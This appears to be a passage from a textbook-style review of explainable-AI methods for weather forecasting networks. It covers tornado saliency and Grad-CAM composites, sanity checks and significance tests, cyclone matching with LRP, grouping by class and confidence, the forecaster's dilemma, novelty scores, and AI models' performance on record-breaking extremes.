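### Composite maps for tornado forecasts

The network in McGovern and colleagues' article was a forerunner of the tornado network. It used flat radar maps, such as the average rotation between 2 and 4 km above the ground, instead of a three-dimensional image. The researchers made composites of the 100 best hits, worst false alarms, worst misses and best correct nulls from the network's validation data.

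The averaged storms look much like those for the later network, with supercells for the best hits and false alarms and stretched-out storms for the worst misses. In the saliency map for the best hits, the tornado probability rises strongly with reflectivity, spectrum width and rotation where these are already strongest, in the storm's rotating updraft. It falls strongly with reflectivity behind the storm. McGovern and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network gives higher probabilities to storms that stand apart from their neighbours and have sinking air at the rear that is not too cold, two conditions forecasters know well.

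The false alarms have weaker maxima of all these quantities but nearly the same saliency map. McGovern and colleagues conclude that strengthening these maxima to the level of the best hits would greatly raise the probability. That can't be literally true of storms whose probability is already near 100%. In the later GridRad network, the worst false alarms had a mean probability of 98.8%, so their mean could rise by at most 1.2 percentage points.

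This is a general difficulty with saliency maps of extreme cases. The network computes a score $z$ and squeezes it into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function called a sigmoid. The gradient of the probability is then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}.$$

The GridRad network's mean forecast probability is 99.2% for its best hits and 8.6% for its worst misses. At those probabilities, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.008 for the hits and 0.079 for the misses, so the saliency would be ten times weaker for the hits even if the score were equally sensitive to rotation in both kinds of storm. Analysts can compare the patterns of two composites with such different forecasts, but should not read much into which one has the larger values.

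The rotation maxima in the worst misses are about a tenth of those in the best hits. The probability rises with reflectivity in the core and, more weakly, with rotation and spectrum width there. It falls with reflectivity behind the core and, less strongly, in front of it. The best correct nulls have a similar saliency map and an even weaker core.

These maps suggest that the misses occur because the network lowers the probability whenever there is strong echo next to the storm. Cells within lines have neighbours by definition, so they would get low probabilities. The later network behaved in much the same way. Lagerquist (2020), in *Significance-tested and physically constrained interpretation of a deep-learning model for tornadoes*, counted 67 storms in quasi-linear systems among that network's 100 worst misses. In the saliency composite for those misses, the probability rises with every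 radar quantity inside the storm and falls with every one around it. The misses alone cannot show whether this behaviour is a fault.

### A Grad-CAM map with nothing on it

McGovern and colleagues also made Grad-CAM composites for different convolutional layers. For the best hits, the evidence for a tornado in the shallowest layer peaks in the rotating updraft, near the hook, and extends along the right flank, next to the warm, moist air that feeds the storm. The map for the deepest layer is smoother and more confined to the updraft. For the false alarms, the area of evidence is smaller and extends along the direction of motion instead of the right flank. In these composites, Grad-CAM distinguishes the hits from the false alarms somewhat better than saliency does.

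For the worst misses, the map from the deepest of the four layers was zero everywhere, so McGovern and colleagues published the map from the third layer instead. With each deeper layer, the area with evidence had moved away from the centre of the image until it disappeared. They attribute this to the network's very low probabilities for these cases, and infer that, for the network, the radar image as a whole did not support a tornado forecast.

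Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero, so a blank map means only that the weighted feature maps added up to zero or less at every position. It doesn't show that the network ignored the radar image. The image may have contained nothing relevant, or it may have contained strong evidence against a tornado, such as a neighbouring storm, and the map would be blank in either case. Because Grad-CAM scores are never negative, they can't cancel in an average. A blank composite therefore reveals more about individual cases than most composites do, since it means that practically all of the 100 maps were blank.

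A low probability doesn't always produce a blank map. Lagerquist's composite for the later network also uses the deepest layer and a set of misses, with a mean forecast of only 8.6%, but it shows evidence for a tornado, with a maximum where reflectivity and rotation are strongest. It shows none in the part of the storm that makes its linear shape obvious. The blank map was therefore specific to one network and one layer.

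### Three sanity checks

All of these composites agree well with what meteorologists know about tornadoes, which is encouraging, but an explanation map can look sensible without reflecting anything the network learned. Most explanation methods pass information through the same small filters that the network uses to scan the image, and a storm is what stands out most in a radar image. A map that only traces the storm's outline will highlight the core, the hook and the flanks, which an expert will recognize.

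In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed three checks for this problem. Each compares the real maps with dummy maps that cannot contain what the trained network learned.

- **Edge detector.** The analyst replaces the network with a fixed filter that responds wherever neighbouring values differ. The filter has never had any training. If its maps look like the network's, the network's maps may be little more than outlines.
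- **Randomized weights.** The analyst replaces the trained weights in one or more layers with random numbers and computes the maps again. If they barely change, they do not depend on what those layers learned.
- **Randomized labels.** The analyst shuffles the tornado labels among the storms and trains a new network on them. This network can memorize which storms have which label, but it cannot learn how storms and tornadoes are related. If its maps look like those of the properly trained network, they do not reflect that relationship.

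McGovern and colleagues ran only the edge-detector check and judged by eye that the filter's maps were markedly different from the network's. Judging by eye is a weakness of the original checks too, because two maps always differ somewhere and an analyst who likes the real map will tend to notice the differences.

### A significance test for composites

Lagerquist, McGovern and Gagne (2020), in *Using Machine Learning and Model Interpretation and Visualization Techniques*, replaced the visual comparison with a Monte Carlo test, a test that works out by repeated random shuffling how large a difference chance alone could produce. It compares the composite of the real maps with the composite of the dummy maps in four steps:

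1. Convert the values in all the maps to percentiles, so that the test compares where a map has its high and low values and not how large they are.
2. Shuffle the real and dummy maps together, divide them at random into two sets, make a probability-matched mean of each, and record the difference at every grid point. Repeat this 10,000 times.
3. Compute the true difference between the real composite and the dummy composite.
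4. Call the difference at a grid point significant if it falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the shuffled differences there.

Every shuffled composite is stretched in the same way as the real one, so the test accounts for the noise that the probability-matched mean amplifies. The shuffling also moves whole maps rather than single points, so neighbouring points, which tend to have similar values, stay together.

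Lagerquist, McGovern and Gagne argue that the test therefore needs no separate correction for the thousands of points it covers. But even if the real and dummy maps were of exactly the same kind, about 5% of the points would come out as significant on average, so the right baseline for the share of significant points is 5%.

The test on randomized labels took longer because the group could not at first get a network to memorize the shuffled labels. By October 2020, Lagerquist had results for all three checks. The table gives the share of grid points where the real and dummy composites differed significantly.

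| Composite | Edge detector | Randomized weights | Randomized labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, best hits | 20% | 23% | 16% |
| Saliency, worst misses | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Grad-CAM, best hits | 66% | 69% | 81% |
| Grad-CAM, worst misses | 65% | 65% | 74% |

The saliency composites differ from the dummies at several times the chance rate, so they depend at least partly on training. But at roughly four in five points, the test could not distinguish the ranking of values in the saliency composite from that produced by an edge detector, a network with one scrambled layer, or a network trained on meaningless labels. These results support a more modest conclusion than that of Lagerquist, McGovern and Gagne, who say the maps seem to reflect real physical relationships that the network learned.

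For the best hits, the map differs from the edge detector's output mainly at 2 km above the ground. Above that level, an untrained filter can reproduce most of the map's shape. The check therefore gives some support to the high saliency for rotation at 2 km. It gives much less support to the finding that the probability rises with reflectivity in the upper part of the core, because the core stands out from its surroundings and an edge detector would highlight it anyway.

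The saliency maps may still be right. The network may respond to the outline of a storm, and a correct explanation would then resemble the output of an edge detector. With 100 storms, the test can also miss a small but real difference. Lagerquist converted the values to percentiles to make the test stricter, but this discards any difference in magnitude. The edge detector's raw values, for example, were clearly different from the network's. Still, where the real and dummy maps agree, the composite is not evidence for any particular account of what the network does, however well it matches the textbooks.

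Grad-CAM does much better. Some of its lead over the edge detector could come from the coarse grid of the deepest layer, which produces smooth patches that do not resemble fine outlines. The coarse grid cannot explain the results of the other two checks, where the dummy maps come from a network with the same layers and the real maps still differ from them at 65% to 81% of the points. The Grad-CAM composites clearly depend on the trained weights and on the true labels. The checks do not show whether the composites also correctly describe how the network reached its forecasts.

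A network's design can also leave artefacts in its explanation maps. Guillaume-Castel and Sobolowski (2025), in *Can a neural network learn atmospheric dynamics for extreme rainfall?*, averaged the maps of correctly forecast winter rain events for three network designs. They used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one. The three networks relied on broadly similar regions, but one average showed the shape of the network's small filters and another showed a pattern of four-by-four blocks. Averaging more cases cancels random noise, which falls in a different place in each map, but it doesn't remove these artefacts because they can fall in the same place every time.

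### What an average can hide

Even a composite that passes every check describes only the set as a whole, and individual forecasts can depend on something else. Suppose that 70 of 100 tornado forecasts depend on the hook echo and each of the other 30 depends on a different irrelevant spot. The irrelevant spots never coincide, so the average has a clear maximum at the hook and almost nothing elsewhere. The probability-matched mean is even more misleading, because it pools the scores from all the storms, including the high scores at the irrelevant spots, and assigns the highest to the points around the hook.

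Looking at individual maps, as McGovern and colleagues did, partly addresses the problem. But "conceptually similar" remains an impression unless the analyst defines a physical explanation beforehand and then counts the forecasts that have one.

### Matching each forecast to a cyclone

The preprint *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones* (Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski, 2026) reports such a count for a problem with a known answer. Heavy rain in Western Norway comes mostly from low-pressure systems, or cyclones, that cross the North Atlantic and push moist air against the Scandinavian mountains. If the network has learned this, its explanation map for a rainy day should highlight a cyclone.

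The data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. Each input is one day's map of sea-level pressure and the two components of the wind about 1.5 km up, on a 128 by 128 grid covering much of the Northern Hemisphere. A small convolutional network uses this map to predict the probability of heavy rain on that day and each of the next six. Heavy rain means a regional average above 23.2 mm in a day, which happens on 5% of days. The network was trained on data from 1979–2008 and tested on data from 2017–2024.

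Guillaume-Castel and colleagues measure skill by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted events that occur, and recall is the share of actual events that the network predicts. The area summarizes both across all probability thresholds. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that always gives the same probability scores the frequency of the event, which is 0.05 here. The network scores 0.60 for the same day, 0.15 three days ahead and 0.11 six days ahead. Using today's heavy rain as the forecast scores slightly above 0.1 for the next day and about 0.06 after that.

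They then took all 840 days with heavy rain between 1979 and 2024 and computed an LRP map for each of the seven forecasts of each event, 5,880 maps in all. A program matched every map to a separate record of cyclone tracks:

1. Scale the map so that its positive relevance adds up to 100%.
2. Find connected patches in which every pixel holds more than 0.1% of the relevance, about 16 times what it would hold if the relevance were spread evenly.
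3. Discard any patch with less than 10% of the relevance in total.
4. Link a patch to a cyclone if any part of it lies within 500 km of the cyclone's centre.
5. Assign the forecast to the cyclone with the strongest patch, or to none if no patch qualifies.

| Days before the event | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts matched to a cyclone | 93% | 86% | 72% | 54% | 37% | 30% | 34% |

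The matched cyclones are mostly of the expected kind. Their median central pressure is 969 hPa, compared with 997 hPa for all cyclones in the record, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. On the day of the event, most of them are in the European sector, mainly just off Norway. One day earlier, more than half of all forecasts rely on a cyclone in the eastern Atlantic. Almost none rely on cyclones over Asia, the Pacific or the tropics.

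These shares come from counting individual forecasts, so they don't hide unusual cases as an average can. On the day of the event, about 60 forecasts (7%) have no matching cyclone, and an analyst could inspect each one.

Much of the decline at longer lead times occurs because many of the cyclones had not yet formed. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues traced the cyclones behind the same-day forecasts back in time and found that their number falls in a broadly similar way. At longer leads, however, there are more matches than cyclones that already existed, so some forecasts must rely on a different cyclone from the one that later brought the rain. The authors suggest that the two may be physically related even though the tracking program counts them separately.

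Some of the matches could also be coincidence. The record has about 17 cyclones a day in the area. By a rough calculation, a patch 1,000 km across placed at random on the map would lie within reach of one about a quarter of the time, and more often on the busy North Atlantic route. The match rate at leads of four to six days is not much higher, at 30% to 37%. At each of these leads, about 100 of the forecasts are matched to a cyclone already in the European sector, which would normally have moved on before the rain. Matching the maps to the cyclones of another, randomly chosen day would give a more reliable chance rate. The 93% match rate for same-day forecasts is far too high to be coincidence.

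Their example of an individual forecast is for heavy rain on 14 August 2005. The network gave a probability of 84% six days ahead and between 85% and 88% on the next three days, while the relevance followed one deepening cyclone towards Norway. This example needs similar care because the event is from the training years, as are most of the 840. Training also gave each heavy-rain day 19 times the weight of any other day, which inflates the probabilities much as the balanced batches did for the tornado network. If that were the only distortion, 84% would correspond to a real chance of about 22%.

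An anonymous referee, in the preprint's public discussion, objects that LRP has always explained single forecasts and that most of the preprint's results are themselves summaries over many cases. The first point is fair, but a count of matched forecasts is a different kind of summary from an average map. More seriously, the referee objects that the study covers only days with heavy rain and does not separate correct forecasts from wrong ones. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues included events with low forecast probabilities because a relevant cyclone can increase a probability without raising it above the threshold. But these results do not show whether the network also highlights a strong cyclone on days without heavy rain, or whether forecasts based on a cyclone are correct more often than others. The referee asks for separate results for hits, misses, false alarms and correct nulls. The authors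 replied in September 2026, and the review is still open.

The sanity checks would also be useful here, because a deep cyclone is the most conspicuous object on a pressure map and an edge detector would probably find it too. Randomizing one layer's weights and repeating the matching would show how much of the 93% depends on training. The network's only inputs were pressure and wind, so it could not have relied on moisture even if moisture were the better predictor.

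## Grouping cases by true class, conditions and confidence

The cyclone study selected its cases by what actually happened, using only days with heavy rain. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn recommend splitting the whole test set by outcome, and also by properties such as season or location. This covers ordinary cases as well as the 100 most extreme. Analysts can also sort cases by the network's confidence, which researchers have done mainly for forecasts several weeks ahead.

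### Rare classes in an overall score

Both versions of the tornado network have lower overall accuracy than a forecaster who never predicts a tornado. At its chosen threshold, the GridRad version classified 96.2% of its 130,955 test images correctly, while that forecaster would have got 96.5% right. In the MYRORSS data, where tornadoes are even rarer, the network scored 99.67% and the forecaster would have scored 99.76%.

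Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies for the two classes, weighted by the size of each class. For GridRad,

$$0.0352\times 0.476+0.9648\times 0.980\approx 0.962.$$

The network correctly classified 98% of the non-tornadic images but only 48% of the tornadic ones, which were too few to affect overall accuracy much. If the network had missed every tornado and raised the same false alarms, its accuracy would still have been 94.6%. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn therefore advise always studying each class separately.

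If the output is a quantity, the analyst groups the cases by low, medium and high observed values. GREMLIN's good overall error concealed its underestimates of strong radar echoes, which affected a small group of pixels. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn also tracked the groups during training. Even with the weighted error they adopted to fix the problem, the network learned to estimate weak echoes well first and improved on strong ones much later. Someone watching only the total error could have stopped the training too soon.

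### Grouping by place, season or hour

To group cases by a single property, a meteorologist chooses one that should matter physically and is easy to determine for every case, such as the hour or the storm's strength. The meteorologist divides the property into ranges, assigns each case to one, and plots the network's performance for each range or on a map. If the network performs poorly on one group, the meteorologist then considers what additional information would improve its performance there. Sometimes adding latitude or the time of day to the input is enough.

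Lagerquist and colleagues broke down the tornado network's results by month, hour and 100-km grid cell. Both versions did best from April to July and in the afternoon and evening, when most tornadoes occur. AUC was above 0.9 in most months and hours, with the notable exception of the GridRad version in winter.

The critical success index also rose and fell with the number of tornadic cases, but that is partly built into the index. If $f$ is the share of cases that are tornadic, $H$ the share of tornadic cases the network catches, and $F$ the share of non-tornadic cases for which it raises a false alarm, then

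$$\mathrm{CSI}=\frac{fH}{f+(1-f)F}.$$

Over the whole GridRad test set, $f=0.0352$, $H=0.476$ and $F=0.020$, which gives an index of 0.31. In January, only 1.8% of the images were tornadic, so with the same $H$ and $F$ the index would fall to 0.23, even though the network would separate tornadic from non-tornadic storms just as well. AUC does not depend on the event frequency in this way, so the winter drop in AUC is better evidence of a weakness.

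On the maps, both versions did poorly west of the Rocky Mountains. Lagerquist and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tornadoes there and to poor radar coverage. Because of the mountains and a sparser network, many places are covered by only one or two radars. This makes every radar quantity less accurate, and more training on the same images would not supply the missing information.

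The maps of case numbers also show that eastern Colorado, the northern Great Plains and the Ohio River valley have few tornadoes in the GridRad data, although all three have many in the long-term record. Lagerquist and colleagues expect that adding tornadic storms from these areas would greatly improve the network's performance there.

### Small groups and many comparisons

The winter results are based on very few tornadoes. The last column of the table shows the range in which the share of tornadic cases caught would fall in 95% of such samples, if the network's true rate were 48% in every month and the images were independent.

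| Month | Storm images | Tornadic images | Chance range for the share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 2,644 | 50 | 34–62% |
| January | 975 | 18 | 25–71% |
| February | 3,029 | 82 | 37–59% |

A January result of 30% would therefore be no reason to think the network was worse in January. The true ranges are even wider because the images are not independent. The 18 January images may come from only two or three storms. If there were three storms, and the network caught either all or none of the images from each, it would miss all three storms 14% of the time by chance.

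The winter weakness may still be real. Winter storms were also scarce in the training data, so the network learned largely from storms in other months. The MYRORSS version did worst in winter too, though it shares its test year and tornado reports with the GridRad version. Testing on winter storms from other years would show whether the weakness persists and how large it is.

Lagerquist and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for their scores by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of cases at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recomputed the score. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Drawing single images treats near copies as separate evidence and makes the interval too narrow, so the draws should consist of whole storms or, better still, whole days.

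An interval for one group does not account for the number of groups examined. The critical success index of both versions peaked at 1000 UTC, before dawn in the central United States, and no peak in the number of tornadoes explains this. The interval for that hour generally overlaps with those of the neighbouring hours, and Lagerquist and colleagues think the peak may be sampling error. They give the same explanation for low AUC in areas with few tornadic cases, such as three grid cells on Kentucky's northern border.

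Such oddities are to be expected when there are so many groups. If 24 independent hourly scores each have a 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is

$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 0.71.$$

On a map of 300 grid cells, about 15 intervals would miss. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 24 hours, that means testing each hour at 0.05/24, or about 0.2%, instead of 5%.

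This is very strict for a map with hundreds of cells, where it would hide many real differences. A false-discovery-rate correction instead limits the expected share of false findings among the groups that the analyst flags. In the usual version, the analyst computes a $p$-value for each of $m$ groups, which is the probability of a difference at least that large by chance. After sorting the $p$-values from smallest to largest, the analyst finds the largest $k$ for which

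$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

and flags the first $k$ groups. It also helps to look for weak groups in one year and test them in another.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The month, hour and place of a case are known when the network makes its forecast, but the true class is known only afterwards. Judging forecasts only on cases from one true class can make the worse forecaster look better.

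Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 100 storms a 40% chance of a tornado and another 1,000 storms a 1% chance. Forty storms in the first group and ten in the second produce tornadoes. A second forecaster gives all 1,100 storms a 100% chance. The table compares the two forecasters by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a tornado, 0 for none). A lower score is better.

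| | All 1,100 storms | The 50 tornadic storms |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecaster | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Forecaster who always warns | 0.95 | 0 |

A forecaster who always warns makes no errors on the tornadic storms. All 1,050 of the false alarms that make these warnings worthless are for non-tornadic storms.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed that the problem extends beyond such crude strategies. They simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a predictable signal with variance 1/3 and unpredictable noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster knows the signal and makes the best possible forecast. A second ignores the signal and always gives the long-term distribution. A third knows the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

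| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of observations | Weighted proper score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Long-term distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Exaggerated by 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

The exaggerated forecast is by far the worst overall but the best on extreme cases. An observation usually becomes extreme because the signal is high and noise pushes it higher, and nobody can forecast the noise. Among cases with an observed value of 2, the best possible forecast averages only 0.67, which is 1.33 too low. The exaggerated forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high, so it is slightly closer.

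This also affects the grouping of quantities by true value. Even a perfect version of GREMLIN would underestimate the strongest observed echoes on average, so only a larger underestimate is evidence of a flaw in the network.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma (2023)* points out that forecasters who expect to be evaluated only after a disaster have an incentive to exaggerate the risk, because nobody will examine their forecasts for the days when nothing happened. Lerch and colleagues mention the Italian seismologists who stood trial for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. A court convicted six scientists in 2012, and they were acquitted in 2015.

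Weighting the training error by the outcome pushes a network in the same direction. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the probabilities that he or she really believes. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. GREMLIN's training used such a weight, $w(y)$. The estimate $x$ that minimizes the expected weighted squared error is

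$$x=\frac{\mathrm{E}[w(Y)\,Y]}{\mathrm{E}[w(Y)]}.$$

If a pixel has a 10% chance of a 50-dBZ echo and a 90% chance of a 10-dBZ echo, the best estimate with equal weights is the mean, 14 dBZ. If errors on the strong echo count nine times as much, the best estimate becomes 30 dBZ. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn wanted strong echoes to appear in the output and accepted less accuracy on weak ones, which is reasonable for their purpose, but the output no longer estimates the average echo. The half-tornadic training batches inflated the tornado network's probabilities in the same way.

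The first remedy is to group cases by forecast value instead of outcome. Of the storms that the calibrated forecaster gave a 40% chance of producing a tornado, 40% did. Of the storms that the other forecaster gave a 100% chance, only 4.5% did. Lerch and colleagues see no problem with this kind of grouping, because a good forecast should match the average outcome within every such group.

The second remedy is a weighted proper score, which emphasizes extremes without discarding the other cases. Suppose that a forecast states, for every value $z$, the probability $F(z)$ that the observation $y$ will be no higher than $z$. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

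$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the observation was no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the threshold $z$ and not on what happened. With a weight of 1 at high thresholds and 0 elsewhere, a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of an extreme loses points on every ordinary day. The last column of the table above uses this score with a threshold of 1.64, and it puts the three forecasts back in the right order.

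However, the gap between the best possible forecast and the long-term distribution is small in that column. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary proper scores at detecting which of two forecasts was superior. The dilemma is most serious for events that are hard to predict, such as tornadoes, and disappears when the signal is strong enough that the best forecast also scores best on the extremes.

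Grouping cases by true class is still useful for seeing how well a network separates events from non-events, provided that the analyst looks at both classes. "Storm strength" can be defined from the network's input or from the outcome. Grouping storms by strong rotation in the radar image is safe because the network had that image, but a group of storms that later produced strong tornadoes depends on the outcome.

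### Grouping by the network's confidence

Forecasts for several weeks ahead have little skill on average, because the atmosphere is chaotic. But some states of the atmosphere and ocean make the following weeks more predictable. Meteorologists call forecasts made from these states "forecasts of opportunity".

*Subseasonal Forecasts of Opportunity Identified by an Explainable Neural Network* (Mayer and Barnes, 2021) uses a network's confidence to find forecasts of opportunity. The input is a map of tropical outgoing longwave radiation, which is low where tall, cold storm clouds keep heat from escaping to space. The network predicts whether the height of the 500-hPa pressure surface, a measure of the circulation about 5.5 km up, will be above or below normal at one point in the North Atlantic 22 days later.

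The last layer produces one score for each answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into two positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_1=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}.$$

In Mayer and Barnes's example, scores of 3 and 1 become 0.88 and 0.12, so the confidence is 0.88. They then raised a confidence threshold step by step, which left half of the cases at first and a tenth at the end, and accuracy rose with the threshold.

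*Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks (2020)* uses a neural network to look for forecasts of opportunity. The network predicts from sea-surface temperatures whether Seattle will be warmer or colder than normal three months later. Accuracy need not rise evenly with confidence. Suppose that such a network were right in 60% of all cases, 62% of the more confident half and 80% of the most confident tenth. The rest of the more confident half would then be right only 57.5% of the time, slightly less than the 58% for the less confident half, so high confidence would indicate better accuracy only in the top tenth.

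Grouping by confidence is a form of grouping by forecast value, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma, but the other problems of small groups still apply. The most confident tenth contains few cases, and they tend to come in runs because the conditions that make the network confident can last for weeks. An analyst should also check how often the more common answer was right within the group. If 80% of the confident cases were warm, always answering "warm" would be right 80% of the time.

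Mayer and Barnes then made LRP maps to see where the predictability came from. For correct forecasts, the relevant areas resembled known phases of the Madden–Julian oscillation (MJO), a pair of wetter and drier regions that moves from the Indian Ocean to the central Pacific over about 20 to 90 days. Meteorologists number the phases 1 to 8 by the pair's location. One map looked like phases 3 and 4 and another like phases 7 and 8, both in areas already known to influence weather at higher latitudes. The maps also showed a pattern that might be a new source of predictability.

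Choosing only the correct forecasts makes the selection depend on the outcome again. With two possible answers, a network that guesses is right half the time. Suppose some forecasts in a confident group rest on a real signal and are always right, while the rest are guesses. If 80% of the group is correct, a quarter of the correct forecasts are lucky guesses. A new pattern in the maps therefore calls for particular caution. Comparing the maps for confident correct forecasts with those for confident wrong ones would be a useful check. If a pattern is just as common among the wrong ones, it is probably not a source of predictability.

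### Later tests of confident forecasts

*Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections (2025)* applied the idea to winter weather regimes over Europe. It defines a forecast of opportunity as one with confidence above the 90th percentile, and averages the results over 100 trained networks so that they do not depend on chance in a single training run. The number of correct forecasts of opportunity varied with the regime, the lead time in weeks and the network design, broadly in line with overall skill. The paper presents this as further evidence that the networks are well calibrated, but establishing that would also require the number of forecasts of opportunity that were wrong.

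A percentile also fixes the number of confident cases in advance, so a tenth of the forecasts pass even if none is reliable. *Uncertainty-permitting machine learning reveals sources of dynamic sea level predictability (2025)* instead counts a forecast as confident if it gives a probability below 5% or above 95% that the sea level will be higher than normal. At a lead of 20 days, 68% of the forecasts at one location and 63% at another were confident. At 120 days, the shares were 47% and 30%. With a fixed cutoff, the confident group shrinks as prediction gets harder. Calibration is also easy to check, because at least 95% of the confident forecasts should have the right sign.

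Researchers have also combined confidence with a known condition. Mayer, Chapman and Manriquez (2024) gave a network separate inputs for the MJO and for ENSO, the cycle of El Niño and La Niña in the tropical Pacific. They shuffled one input at a time and found that ENSO contributed more to the skill. They then looked at confident, correct forecasts made while ENSO was neutral. Unusually strong or persistent MJO events provided most of the predictability in that group, and the opportunities for skillful forecasts came mainly in late winter.

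Known conditions can also help forecasters decide when to use a method. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting (2022)* describes a statistical correction for weather models and uses Shapley values to identify the climate conditions in which it is most likely to help. Shapley values divide the credit for an improvement fairly among several variables. One application was forecasting precipitation three to four weeks ahead. In *Errors of Opportunity*, Cahill (2023) trained networks to predict when a conventional weather model would make errors.

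The most confident tenth of a network's forecasts may be highly accurate in one test period but less accurate in another. *Assessing decadal variability of subseasonal forecasts of opportunity using explainable AI* used a large set of climate-model simulations and found that the predictability the tropics provide varies from decade to decade. Mayer (2022), in *Application of neural networks to subseasonal to seasonal predictability*, compared simulations of past and future climates, and of futures with and without sunlight-reflecting particles injected into the stratosphere. The differences in skill were generally largest among the confident forecasts, so a comparison of overall scores might have missed them.

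## Selecting rare, record-breaking and unfamiliar cases

Grouping by confidence finds a network's most confident forecasts. Analysts also look for situations that are probably hard because the training data contained few or none like them. They can find these without checking how the forecasts turned out. A list of record-hot days, unlike a list of the worst misses, contains both good and bad forecasts, so an analyst can work out how often the network fails in such heat and run other networks on the same days.

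Analysts can select cases by scoring how unusual each input is, by choosing events beyond the historical range, or by choosing well-known disasters. Only the score is available when the network makes its forecast. Record-breaking events and disasters are identified by the weather that followed, so selecting them brings back the forecaster's dilemma.

### Novelty scores

McGovern and colleagues examined the inputs of their tornado network with novelty detection, a method scientists had already used to flag interesting images from the Mars rovers. The method compares a trial set of storms with a baseline set using the network's features, here the 6,400 numbers that the last pooling layer passes to the first dense layer.

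1. Run both sets through the network and record the features of every storm.
2. Use singular-value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation among the baseline storms.
3. Rebuild the features of each trial storm from these patterns alone.
4. Rank the trial storms by how much the rebuilding loses.
5. Turn the original and the rebuilt features back into radar images with a second network, and subtract one image from the other. The difference shows which parts of the storm are novel.

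If $\mathbf f$ is a storm's feature vector, $\mathbf m$ the baseline mean and $U$ a matrix with the chosen patterns as its columns, the usual score for step 4 is

$$N(\mathbf f)=\left\lVert(\mathbf f-\mathbf m)-UU^{\top}(\mathbf f-\mathbf m)\right\rVert .$$

Suppose a network has only two features, and in the baseline storms the second is always twice the first, as in (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). A storm at (10, 20) fits this pattern exactly and scores 0, although its values are far beyond those of any baseline storm. For a storm at (2, 0), the closest point that fits the pattern is (0.4, 0.8), which gives a score of about 1.8. The method therefore finds unusual combinations of features but can miss an extreme storm of a familiar type. It also misses anything the network doesn't use, because the features contain only what the network extracts for its forecast.

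The 100 most novel tornadic storms in the validation data had little echo on their right side, where air flows into the storm. They had high spectrum width in the core and the rotating updraft, strong rotation to the right of the storm, and weak rotation at middle levels on the left side of the core. The strong rotation on the right is doubtful, because McGovern and colleagues warn that the second network adds low-level rotation there by itself.

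This network forecasts isolated storms with strong rotation best, so these storms may not have been hard to forecast. The choice of baseline could explain this. McGovern and colleagues introduce the method with an example that uses non-tornadic storms as the baseline and tornadic storms as the trial set. The most novel storms are then the tornadic storms that least resemble non-tornadic ones, and those are probably easy to forecast.

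In a conference poster, Lagerquist and colleagues apply the method to another network, which forecasts whether a simulated storm will develop strong rotation. The baseline was 100 random storms from 2015, most of them weak, and the trial set was the 100 storms from that year that later developed the strongest rotation. The novel parts were a strong core, rotating winds near it and a lack of neighbouring storms. These features show how strong storms differ from weak ones, but they don't show which storms were unfamiliar to the network.

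To find unfamiliar cases, an analyst would use the training data as the baseline and new storms as the trial set, whatever their outcome. Plotting forecast error against novelty would then show whether unfamiliar storms are harder to forecast. Neither study reports such a comparison.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Weather records give a simpler definition of an unfamiliar case. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to test AI models that forecast global weather. Such a model uses the current state of the atmosphere to forecast its state some hours later, then repeats the step to reach further ahead. The paper compares the AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

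Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied most of the models' training data, to find the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed for each grid cell and calendar month. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one case in 1,100 was a heat record. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells and on several days, so these records are not all separate events.

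The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, all from 2023. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time, with the widest gap at short lead times. HRES also did better on the records of 2018. It outperformed the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather too, even though the operational GraphCast had extra training on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year.

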